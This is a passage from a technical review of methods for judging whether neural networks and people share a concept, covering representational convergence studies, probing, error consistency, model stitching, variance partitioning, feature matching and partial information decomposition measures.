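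*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore adds a global score that depends only on which inputs are related. For each model, it connects all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models have in common. This score also rose with capability, and its correlation with mutual nearest neighbours across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

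They then gave each common link less weight the more its relative length differed between the models. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global score to 34.9%. Stricter settings also flattened the trend with capability. This is good evidence that distances converge less than relations do. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links in the "global" score are local.

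Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question in *Back into Plato's Cave* whether the neighbours in these studies are really close. Among only 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items and kept k at 10, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so models can still share neighbours at that scale. When k instead grew in proportion to the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable.

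They also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models, using 55 models in all. It did not continue when they measured capability by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average alignment did. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by next-word prediction or common-sense language understanding.

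In a further experiment using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, vision models agreed with language models 83% to 92% as much as they agreed with each other when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as much when measured by RSA. Three directions of variation accounted for 80% of the CKA weight. The high CKA scores thus mainly reflect a few broad distinctions, much as the outdoor bit dominates in the constructed example. The vision and language models may well share a broad category such as "animal", but these scores do not identify which categories they share and give little reason to expect that they share finer concepts.

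More alignment does not necessarily mean better models either. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on independent noisy samples of the same problem. For a simple linear network they derived the correlation between the learned representations. If signal and noise are equally strong and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, it is:

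ρ = α(1 − α)/(2 − α) for α < 1, and ρ = (α − 1)/α for α > 1

The correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero at α = 1 and rises to 0.8 at α = 5. More data can therefore make networks less alike before it makes them more alike. Alignment between nonlinear networks, including classifiers trained on real data, also had a minimum near the point where the network can just fit its training data. In both settings, better performance on new data did not always come with stronger alignment.

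Other recent work favours convergence. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that directional structure is substantially preserved across 44 vision and language encoders. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how representations affect a model's output. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the CKA between these sets of directions rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. They corrected CKA for width, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002, so chance does not explain the result. Much of the similarity is already present in the fixed vectors that the models use to choose output words, which have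 a CKA of 0.64.

Murphy and Brostow also tested words individually. They used some words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then used that rotation to transfer the directions for other words. Between language models, the transferred directions had 92% of the steering effect of those transferred with an unrestricted linear map. Adding a direction from a model trained only on text to a vision–language model's representation of a photograph of a dog changed the answer from "dog" to "elephant". These tests are stronger evidence about particular concepts than any of the overall scores, because each involves a named word and a measurable effect on the output. However, they do not measure how much information the models share, since a direction that changes an answer need not be the one that carries the information about what the photograph shows.

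## Methods that compare systems on a particular concept

Other methods start from a concept, a task or a single feature instead of a whole representation. Researchers did not design them as redundancy measures, so most of their links to redundancy come from comparing definitions, not from published theorems.

### Probing

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a network's activations, using the correct label for each input. Its accuracy on new inputs indicates how well the network represents the concept. To compare two networks, the researcher trains one probe on each. Even if both probes reach 90% accuracy, the networks may not share the concept.

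The two systems' probe scores only estimate I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y), so inferring a shared concept from equal probe accuracy relies on MMI's convention. Training a separate probe for each component of the concept avoids this problem when the systems encode different halves of a two-bit concept, a case where MMI reports one bit of redundancy.

Probe scores can also be far from the true mutual information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work with *usable information*, which limits an observer to one family of predictors, such as linear ones:

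usable information = lowest loss without the activations − lowest loss with them

The loss is cross-entropy, which can be measured in bits. If the concept is the exclusive-or of two neurons that contain independent fair bits, the mutual information is 1 bit. But a linear probe can do no better than assign a probability of 50% to every input, so the usable information is zero. Accuracy is a further simplification, because two classifiers with the same accuracy can carry different amounts of information. The earlier classifier with only false alarms is right on 75% of photographs and carries 0.311 bits, while one that is right on 75% of each kind of photograph carries only 0.189 bits.

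A third probe, trained on both networks' activations together, would estimate the missing quantity, I(X1,X2;Y). This quantity determines the admissible range and distinguishes networks that make the same errors from networks that make independent errors. The probe has to be flexible enough to use combinations of activations, because a linear joint probe would miss an exclusive-or between the networks.

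### Error consistency

Error consistency compares answers instead of activations, so it also works for people. Both systems classify the same inputs, and the researcher records only whether each answer is right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to test whether networks and people use the same strategy. Two observers who are usually right will often agree by chance, so the method uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this:

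κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two systems that are each right on 90% of photographs of either kind, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| Errors of the two systems | Observed agreement | κ | BROJA redundancy (bits) |
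|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same photographs | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Independent | 0.82 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Never on the same photograph | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.531 |

BROJA cannot distinguish the rows, whereas κ depends on how the systems' errors vary together. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group visual elements, shows that κ is a rescaled covariance between whether a model is right on an item and the share of people who are right on it.

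κ does not measure an amount of information, however. Two systems that are right only 60% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no concept, and always err together, have a κ of 1 but share just 0.029 bits. The pointwise measures also compare systems input by input, yet they rank the first two rows of the table in the opposite order. In the different-inputs case, one network is right exactly when the other is wrong, if a missing answer counts as an error. κ is then −1, the lowest possible value.

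Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as a necessary but insufficient sign of a shared strategy. Whether they are necessary depends on where the errors come from, because two people with the same strategy could have a κ of zero if their errors came from independent lapses of attention. The consistency between people is therefore a better benchmark for a model than a κ of 1.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks. Error consistency (κ) between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for images whose texture conflicted with their shape. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. Later models have a higher κ with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

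In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which people saw altered images for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and text, had a κ of 0.28. The previous record, set by the image generator Imagen, was 0.31. Blurring the images before OpenCLIP processed them raised its κ to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to the consistency between people. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels, as Imagen does, gave 0.35. The network was unchanged, so part of the original gap came from fine detail in the images. Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur resembles the filtering in human vision during brief glimpses.

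On the grouping task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, the strongest frontier models agreed with a panel of ten people at a κ of 0.54 to 0.59, while pairs of people averaged 0.489. The most typical person reached 0.616 against the panel, so the models were within the human range. Accuracy did not guarantee similarity to people. SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its correctness on each item correlated with human accuracy at only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

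Low values of κ are hard to interpret because a difference in accuracy between two systems limits how high κ can be. In the 2020 experiment with silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54% on average. Even if a network with 54% accuracy failed on every image that people failed on, κ could not exceed about 0.56. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes that study's low scores at least partly to differences in accuracy. Its simulations also show that κ is sensitive to decision bias, such as a tendency to choose one answer when in doubt.

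With more than two categories, two systems can mislabel the same image differently. For example, one may call a cat a dog while the other calls it a truck. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) therefore also reports *misclassification agreement*, which is κ computed on the labels for only the images that both systems get wrong. This measure adds no information for a yes-or-no concept, because each image has only one possible wrong label.

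### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher connects the early layers of one network, the *sender*, to the later layers of another, the *receiver*, through a small added layer, and trains only that layer. The usual score is the accuracy of the combined network relative to the receiver's own, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) explains.

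The stitch resembles a garbling, but it is usually linear, so it can fail where a garbling exists. A stitch trained on one task can also succeed without one, because it only has to do well at that task, whereas a garbling has to match the other system for every decision. For example, the two earlier classifiers, one with only false alarms and the other with only misses, are both right 75% of the time. Passing either one's labels to the other's output stage keeps the accuracy at 75%, although neither is a garbling of the other.

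Both relations have a direction. A network's layer can always be stitched into the next one, because the network itself supplies the map, but the reverse may fail if information is lost between them. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models and found that stitching was often much better in one direction. They recommend taking the lower of the two scores. With rare exceptions, scores were at least as high on the 20 broad categories of the CIFAR-100 image dataset as on its 100 narrow ones. Two networks can therefore be interchangeable for recognising vehicles but not for telling a bus from a train.

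They also state a theorem that if stitching is perfect, with an optimal receiver and unrestricted stitches, the receiver's activations add no information about the target to the sender's. The independent-errors case is a counterexample, because either system's labels can replace the other's without increasing the loss, yet each system adds 0.211 bits about the target to the other. The proof shows only that the sender has at least as much information about the target as the receiver, and the two may have different information. The paper's version for restricted predictors avoids this problem by letting an observer use only one network at a time. Perfect stitching in both directions therefore supports the claim that either network could replace the other on the task, which is close to BROJA's view of sharing.

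Several experiments show that stitching can succeed between networks that may have little in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of small image networks to much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced activations that worked in the receiving network despite being unlike its own, but their direct test of this was inconclusive.

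Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, controlled what the networks could learn by training one on digits with random backgrounds, so that it classified by shape, and another only on patches of colour. In their main test images, each digit had its own background colour. Stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy on these images than the shape network had alone.

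This result is correct if the target is the label. Colour and shape each determine the label in these images, so every non-negative measure counts all the information about the label as shared. Smith and colleagues object that the networks use different cues. No test can show this difference on images where the cues always coincide, but a test on images with random colours would.

Other experiments in the paper are more damaging to stitching. A network trained on grey digits classified plain colour patches with 100% accuracy once a stitch connected it to the colour network. A photograph classifier, whose own accuracy was 76.1%, classified random noise arranged in one cluster per class with at least 96.6% accuracy when the noise entered at the third block of layers or later. The last layer of a birdsong network classified features of photographs from ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, while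 the birdsong network was 78.0% accurate on songs.

In each case, the stitch learned from the labels which cluster to send to which output. Such a stitch is close to a probe of the sender, because the receiver supplies little more than a set of outputs. Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked largely because the representations formed separate clusters.

A stricter alternative, *direct matching*, trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations on each input, whereas a garbling only has to match probabilities. With independent errors, for example, no transformation of one system's labels can match the other's on more than 82% of inputs.

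The way a stitch is trained can also make compatible networks look incompatible. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, connected DINOv2, trained only on images, to SigLIP2, trained on images and text. When they joined the networks at the second of 24 layers and trained the stitch on the task, accuracy was 25.1%. Training the stitch first to match SigLIP2's final features raised accuracy to 51.7%, close to the 53.5% of a linear probe on SigLIP2. Training it to match activations at the join made those activations very similar, but SigLIP2's later layers amplified the small remaining differences.

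At deeper positions, the combined networks outperformed probes on either network. They also outperformed controls in which the same stitch connected a network to itself, so the stitch's extra capacity does not explain the gain. Mai and colleagues conclude that the networks have complementary strengths. The combined network receives the image only through the sender's early layers, so it cannot contain more information about the label than those layers do, and the receiver must have made that information easier to use.

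Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a test of whether two networks rely on different cues. They adjust random noise until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. They then train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's responses to these artificial images, and test it on ordinary ones. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, it responds differently to the artificial image and the real one, so the stitch learns the wrong map. The method reduced the failures that Smith and colleagues had found. Under this test, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to cause errors) were less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

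### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning, or commonality analysis, measures how much of a brain recording or a set of human ratings two models explain in common. It uses R², the fraction of the variance that a model's predictions explain:

common variance = R² of model 1 + R² of model 2 − R² of both together

This is the formula for co-information with explained variance in place of mutual information. Daube, Giordano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively comparing predictive models with the Partial Information Decomposition*, illustrate the similarity with Gaussian data. Two models' predictions each have a correlation of 0.5 with the recording, and only the correlation between the predictions varies. The formulas give these values:

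| Correlation between predictions | Common variance | Co-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.214 | −0.489 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | −0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.208 |

Under BROJA and MMI, redundancy is 0.208 bits in every row, and only the synergy changes. In the second row, for example, the synergy is 0.293 bits and the common variance is zero. In the third row, the two columns differ in sign. Positive co-information proves that there is some redundancy, but a small positive common variance does not.

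Researchers who think of common variance as an overlap are puzzled when it is negative. Some take negative values as a sign of a "suppressor" variable, and others apply ad hoc corrections. Daube and colleagues suggest that negative common variance may reflect synergy, as negative co-information does.

A constructed example shows how a shared feature can disappear from the common variance even when the choice of measure is not in dispute. Suppose a brain response depends equally on whether a video shows an animal and whether the camera moves, and the two are independent. The first model contains the animal feature and random noise. The second contains the animal feature and the sum of the camera feature and the same noise, which is strong enough to hide the camera's movement. Each model alone explains half of the variance. Together they explain all of it, because subtracting the noise reveals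 the movement. Both models therefore explain the same half, and the other half is synergy. But the common variance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so each model appears to explain half of the variance uniquely.

Daube and colleagues applied partial information decomposition to the predictions of models of auditory cortex responses to speech. The information from a model based on phonetic features was almost entirely redundant with that from a simpler acoustic model, and only the acoustic model had unique information.

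The target here was the brain response, but the paper also describes a design with a concept as the target. A brain recording may reflect only simple acoustics even if a researcher can identify speech sounds such as vowels from it. To test this, the researcher can treat the speech sounds as the target, and the recording and an acoustic model's predictions as the two sources. If the sources carry redundant information about the speech sounds, identifying the sounds from the recording is only weak evidence for a more abstract representation in the brain.

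### Matching individual features

A different approach is to extract features from each network and look for counterparts in the others. A *sparse autoencoder* expresses a network's activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active on any one input. People can label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of alignment between such dictionaries. *Translation* means that the second network's decoder reproduces that network's activations from the first network's feature values, and vice versa. *Concept consistency* means that corresponding features have the same values in both networks on every input. Exact consistency is the Gács–Körner condition, since an observer could compute each feature from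 either network alone. Slight noise breaks that condition in real networks, so researchers have to decide how close a match must be.

With linear encoders and decoders, training for either property gives the same encoders as canonical correlation analysis. With sparse autoencoders, the two come apart. Dhimoila and colleagues trained several versions on three vision models and scored each property by tests such as whether removing a feature had the expected effect:

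| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.137 | 0 |
| Trained for translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Trained for both, with 1% of images paired | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| Crosscoder, summed code | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each network alone | 0.319 | 0 |

A *crosscoder* uses one dictionary for both networks. Each network has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs to form a single code from which it reconstructs both sets of activations. As the last two rows show, its shared features need a further check because the summed code can contain "animal" even if only one encoder detects animals. Redundancy requires each source to carry the information on its own, so the last row is the relevant one, and the consistency disappears in that row.

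The training penalty can cause the opposite error. In a crosscoder, each feature has a vector in each network, and a feature whose vector is close to zero in one network counts as specific to the other. The original design penalises the lengths of both vectors to keep the code sparse. Suppose a feature always has an activation of 1 when present, with a strength of 1 in the first network and 0.04 in the second. If training minimises the squared error plus 0.1 times the combined length, the first vector shrinks by 0.05 and the second shrinks to zero. The crosscoder then lists the feature as specific to the first network, even though a probe could read it perfectly from the second if that network has little noise.

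People's judgments support the combined scores to some extent. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature in one network and chose which of two other sets of images came from its counterpart in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from autoencoders trained without alignment. The method assumes that independently trained networks recover the same concepts and does not explicitly model features that only one network has, so it is better at finding counterparts than at testing whether they exist.

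Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, look for features that two networks share and features unique to one of them. For each object class, they split the images into patches and decompose the first network's activations into ten concepts, each with a strength on every patch. They train a linear regression to predict these strengths from the second network's activations. A concept's similarity score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

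This design avoids the dispute over redundancy measures. The target is a concept that the first network's activations fully determine, so the second network cannot add any information about it. The redundancy can then have only one value, which is the information that the second network carries about the concept. The drawback is that the concept comes from the first network and need not match any human concept.

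In a controlled test, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks to identify birds in photographs, some of which had a pink square added. The square appeared only on photographs of one species, the common eider, for the first network, and on half of all photographs, regardless of species, for the second. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The second network's activations predicted the first's pink-square concept with a correlation of about zero, although other concepts still matched well.

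Among networks trained on ordinary photographs, most concepts had similarities above 0.6. Whether 0.6 counts as shared is a choice, since at that similarity the second network predicts only 36% of the variance in the concept's strength. The regression also penalises large weights, which favours concepts that a few neurons encode. For example, if 400 uncorrelated neurons each have a correlation of 0.04 with a concept, and all variables have unit variance, together they predict it with a correlation of 0.8. But at Kondapaneni and colleagues' penalty setting of 0.1, every weight would be zero and the concept would seem to be missing.

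They tested whether a low score matters by replacing a concept's strengths in one network with values predicted from the other, then measuring the effect on the first network's classifications. For important concepts, poorer predictions changed the output more, while replacing unimportant concepts had no effect. One important concept with a low score, from a ResNet-50 network, responded to hands lifting a barbell. The vision transformer ViT-S could not reproduce this concept; its predictions were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people.

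## Matching the measure to the claim

"These two systems share a concept" can mean at least five different things. Each fits a different measure and needs different data.

| Claim | Fitting measure or test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems carry at least this much information about the concept | MMI | A separate score for each system |
| One system could replace the other in any decision about the concept | A garbling test, with deficiency or BROJA for the size of the gap | The table of each system's responses against the labels |
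| Both systems are informative on the same inputs | Counts of joint successes and failures, or I_ccs with its positive and negative parts kept apart | Both systems' responses to the same inputs |
| One variable can be read from both systems | Gács–Körner information for exact matches, Kolchinsky's measure for statistical ones | The same inputs for exact matches, otherwise the two tables |
| Many systems share the concept | The redundancy of the whole group | Every system's score, and preferably joint responses |

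The claim about amounts is the weakest. Two scores of 0.5 bits establish it without any decomposition, and "each system carries at least 0.5 bits" states it more clearly than "the systems share 0.5 bits".

A replacement claim is easy to check for small tables of responses. X2 is a garbling of X1 if there are probabilities k(x2|x1) that satisfy

p(x2|y) = Σ k(x2|x1) p(x1|y)

for every response x2 and every value y. These equations are linear in k, so a standard linear-programming solver can find a solution or show that none exists. With real data, an exact solution can survive sampling error if one system is clearly better. If the two are nearly equal, small errors in the estimated probabilities can rule it out. Deficiency is more useful in that case, because it limits how much an agent could lose by switching systems.

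A researcher can test the claim about the same inputs by counting how often both responses make the true value more probable. This happens on 90% of inputs when the systems make the same errors, on 81% when their errors are independent, and on none in the different-inputs case. But it happens on every input in the different-halves case, so this claim needs a separate check of content.

The claim "one variable can be read from both" is ambiguous. Two systems with independent errors can each supply a label that is right 90% of the time, which is enough for Kolchinsky's measure. But the two labels will sometimes differ, and the Gács–Körner measure requires them to always match. A researcher who means that both systems give the same value on nearly every input should report the rate of agreement.

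For groups, separate scores give an upper limit. If the 150th-highest score among 162 models is 0.4 bits, no 150 of the models share more than 0.4 bits under any decomposition without negative atoms. Pairwise co-informations give a lower limit. What system 1 shares with system 2 and what it shares with system 3 must both fit inside the information that system 1 carries. If they are too large to fit side by side, the excess must be common to all three:

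redundancy of all three ≥ C₁₂ + C₁₃ − I(X1;Y)

For three systems that are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, the limit is 0.320 + 0.320 − 0.531 = 0.109 bits. Each further system adds its co-information with system 1 and subtracts another I(X1;Y), so with four such systems the limit falls below zero and is no longer useful. With ten systems that are each right 99% of the time, the limit is still about 0.38 bits.

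### One table for the four cases

These are the redundancies in bits, grouped where measures agree:

| Measure | Same errors | Independent errors | Different halves | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-overlap, pairwise-reference | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
| I_dep | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.25 |
| I_do, I_MES | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.25 |
| I_RR | 0.531 | 0.387 | 0 | 0.333 |
| I_IG | 0.531 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
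| BROJA, I_red, Kolchinsky's measure | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MMI, I_min, I_RDR | 0.531 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gács–Körner | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I_ccs | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0 | 0 |
| I_PM | 0.531 | 0.816 | 1 | 0 |
| I_sx | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.415 | 0 |
| *Admissible range* | 0.531 | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The independent-errors column contains eight different values for the same data, from 0 to 0.816 bits. A redundancy figure therefore means little unless the researcher names the measure.

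### When both systems decode the concept perfectly

The measures agree if each system determines the concept. Each system then carries H(Y) bits about the concept, as does the pair, so the co-information is also H(Y) bits. The admissible range is therefore a single point, and every non-negative measure counts all the information as shared, as do the three pointwise measures.

If one system identifies the concept perfectly, all non-negative measures agree on the redundancy, because the other system cannot add anything and all the information it carries about the concept is redundant. In general, two non-negative measures cannot differ by more than the uncertainty about the concept that remains after observing the better system. For two systems that are each right 99% of the time with independent errors, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits, and the redundancy ranges from 0.860 to 0.919 bits across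 these measures.

These redundancy measures cannot detect differences in how two systems encode a concept or whether they use it. Suppose one network represents "animal" with a single neuron and another represents it as the exclusive-or of two neurons, which no linear probe could read. Redundancy is still 1 bit, even if the second network never uses the information in its output. A claim that two systems encode a concept in the same way needs a comparison of geometry, or at least of what a linear readout can extract. A claim that both systems rely on the concept needs interventions, such as removing or replacing the relevant activations.

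### Four levels of claim

Van Santen and colleagues sort claims by the support they need, from level 0 to level 3.

*Level 0* claims follow from the Shannon quantities alone. They include claims about the values of the co-information and the endpoints of the admissible range, and statements such as "the systems share at least 0.320 bits under every non-negative measure".

*Level 1* claims depend on a measure. "The systems share 0.531 bits" is one of these whenever the range has any width.

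*Level 2* claims compare the data with a class of models and come with a statistical test. An example is a claim about T, the three-way structure that the two-way tables cannot explain. Since T is part of synergy, a test for T cannot establish that two systems share anything.

*Level 3* claims are about mechanism and need assumptions from outside the data. These include a causal order and the absence of hidden common causes or selection of inputs that could have produced the pattern. The claims also need a scale on which "no interaction" is defined. In one example, two yes-or-no sources add up to a score that sets the log-odds of the target, so they don't interact on that scale and T is zero. Yet as the threshold becomes sharper, MMI's synergy grows from 0.04 to 0.50 bits, and the net synergy grows from 0.002 to 0.19 bits.

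Van Santen and colleagues recommend the bottom of the range as the cautious choice for claims about redundancy or synergy, because it implies no more of either than the net balance requires. For claims about unique information, they recommend the top. A study that reports both how much information the model and the person share and how much only the model has should therefore take the two figures from opposite ends.

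### Choosing a measure, or doing without

Liardi and colleagues suggest first deciding whether independent sources should share information about the target. If two unrelated systems that each encode one part of the target should share none, this rules out MMI, I_min and the other measures that fail independent identity. The choice then depends on what the atoms represent. They cannot be negative if they are amounts that someone could transmit or exploit, but they can be if they are changes of belief. Additivity matters when a study combines results from different scales. The type of data often determines the remaining choice, since some measures exist only for discrete variables, some only for Gaussian ones, and several require every combination of values to have positive probability.

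They also describe two intuitions about sources, the *camel*, in which the sources jointly construct the target, and the *elephant*, in which they are partial, possibly overlapping observations of something that already exists. A measure based on one intuition can appear to have faults that arise only when a critic judges it by the other. A network and a person looking at the same photographs fit the elephant intuition, because whether a photograph shows an animal doesn't depend on either of them.

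Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers need not wait for an agreed measure. Simpler statistics mix redundancy with synergy, and the decomposition's vocabulary helps to specify which of the two a statistic captures. Bounds can sometimes distinguish the two. Their example is a study of people who answered questions alone and with an AI system. On questions the AI could not solve alone, people still did better with it than without it. Riedl and Rosas reason that the AI carried almost no information about the outcome on these questions, so its unique information and the redundancy were both close to zero, whichever measure is used. After ruling out the person's own knowledge, they attribute the remainder to synergy.

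The strategy is sound, but this application has a gap. If the AI source is its solo result, that result is the same on all the questions it failed, and a constant source cannot contribute synergy either. If the source is what the AI wrote during the conversation, its messages may have carried information even though it could not solve the question alone. The same study's formal decomposition also gave positive synergy, and is more direct evidence of it.

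Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report a second measure from a different family that can disagree with the first. This is good advice, but not all the work they cite follows it. One study they cite, on groups of language-model agents, repeated its analysis with MMI and I_min, which agree in all four cases above.

A sceptic can go further and report only what every measure agrees on. For two systems, this includes the co-information and the difference between their unique parts, which always equals I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y). Reporting the admissible range as well requires assuming only that the atoms are non-negative. For larger groups, the *O-information* indicates whether redundancy or synergy dominates, but it doesn't treat any variable as the target. If three networks share only whether a photograph was taken outdoors, their O-information is 1 bit, and adding an unrelated animal label as a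 fourth variable doesn't change it.

An experiment on neurons supports the sceptic's caution. In *A comparison of partial information decompositions*, Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022) applied BROJA, I_dep, I_ccs, I_PM and I_sx to the same recordings from 15 rat neurons. The sources were currents injected at two places in the cell, and the target was the number of spikes. Two of the measures gave much higher redundancy and synergy than the others, and large negative unique parts. The researchers then compared each neuron with and without a drug that dampened one of its inputs. The five measures gave more similar results for this comparison, except for redundancy, the atom that matters most for claims of sharing. For redundancy, two of the measures led to a different statistical conclusion.

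### Label, human judgement or input

The choice of target can change the result more than the choice of measure. Besides the correct label, the target could be the person's answer or the input. If it is the person's answer, that answer is both a source and the target, so the model cannot add any information about it. Every non-negative measure then gives a redundancy equal to the mutual information between the two systems. If the target is the input, any difference between inputs that either system distinguishes counts as information about the target.

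The table gives the admissible range in bits for each choice. X2 is the person. In the last column, each system always gives the same response to the same input.

| Case | Target is the label | Target is the person's answer | Target is the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent errors | 0.320 to 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.320 to 1 |
| Different halves | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
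| Different inputs | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |

Shared mistakes count as shared knowledge when the target is the person's answer, but not when it is the label. Using the person's answer therefore suits a claim that a model predicts human behaviour. The last row shows the danger of using either alternative to the label, because the full bit in common only identifies which system is answering.

People also give different answers to the same photograph on different occasions, which limits how much information any model can share with their answers. Suppose a person always knows whether an animal is present but presses the wrong key 10% of the time. The recorded answers carry 0.531 bits about the label, which is the most that even a perfect model can share with them. The shortfall reflects wrong key presses rather than a gap in the person's concept. Taking the majority of three answers to each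 photograph would raise the figure to 0.816 bits if the slips are independent. Repetition does not remove errors that the person makes every time, nor should it, since they are part of how that person applies the concept.

The limit is just as strict when human judgement is the target. If people split 80 to 20 on every photograph, a person's answer to a given photograph has 0.722 bits of uncertainty. If both answers are equally common overall, H(Y) is 1 bit, so no model can carry more than 0.278 bits about a single person's response. The information one person's responses share with another's, under the same measure, is therefore a fairer benchmark for a model than H(Y).

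### Estimating information from activations

The examples so far have known probabilities. Activations are continuous and high-dimensional, and samples are limited, so a researcher has to estimate the Shannon quantities before using any measure to divide them.

*Binning* replaces each continuous value with one of a few levels and counts the combinations. Kay and colleagues divided each input current into four levels and the spike count into three. Coarse bins discard information, while fine bins leave too few observations in each cell. Van Santen and colleagues give the resulting bias. For three variables with L levels each and N observations, the estimated co-information is too low by about

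(L − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits

With 2,000 inputs, the error is 0.01 bits for four levels but 0.12 bits for eight. It makes systems look more synergistic than they are.

*Gaussian estimators* need only variances and covariances, so they can handle more dimensions. A *copula* version first ranks each variable's values and maps the ranks onto a bell curve, which removes the effect of oddly shaped distributions. Both versions miss relationships that produce no correlation. For example, if a neuron responds strongly to very large and very small animals but weakly to the rest, the estimated information about size in its activity may be zero. Five-point ratings also need care, because dividing a Gaussian variable into steps can create three-way structure that the Gaussian formulas exclude.

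Bias is still a problem when the data have many dimensions. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) applies a faster way to calculate BROJA to brain scans of eight people, with the activity of a visual area in each hemisphere as the target. Before correction, synergy was on average the largest atom for both targets, and also the most biased. Estimates from shuffled responses, which should carry no information, were substantially biased too, so a high uncorrected synergy estimate could be mostly an artefact. A correction based on resampling changed both the total information and how it was divided among the atoms, and left only small errors in the shuffled data. According to the paper, the correction needs further validation at these sample sizes and dimensions.

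*Nearest-neighbour estimators* avoid both bins and Gaussian assumptions. Ehrlich and colleagues use one for the continuous version of I_sx. A statement such as "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2" has probability zero for continuous variables, so they replace its probability with the sum of the two densities. This makes the result depend on units. Recording the first source in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its density by 100, and that density then dominates the sum. This matters for networks because the scale of their activations is often arbitrary. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend standardising variables that have similar distributions, or using copula densities where measurement precision justifies it.

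*Classifier-based bounds* suit a concept with a few labels. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and its cross-entropy on new inputs is its average surprise at the true label. No classifier can do better on average than the true probabilities, so

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

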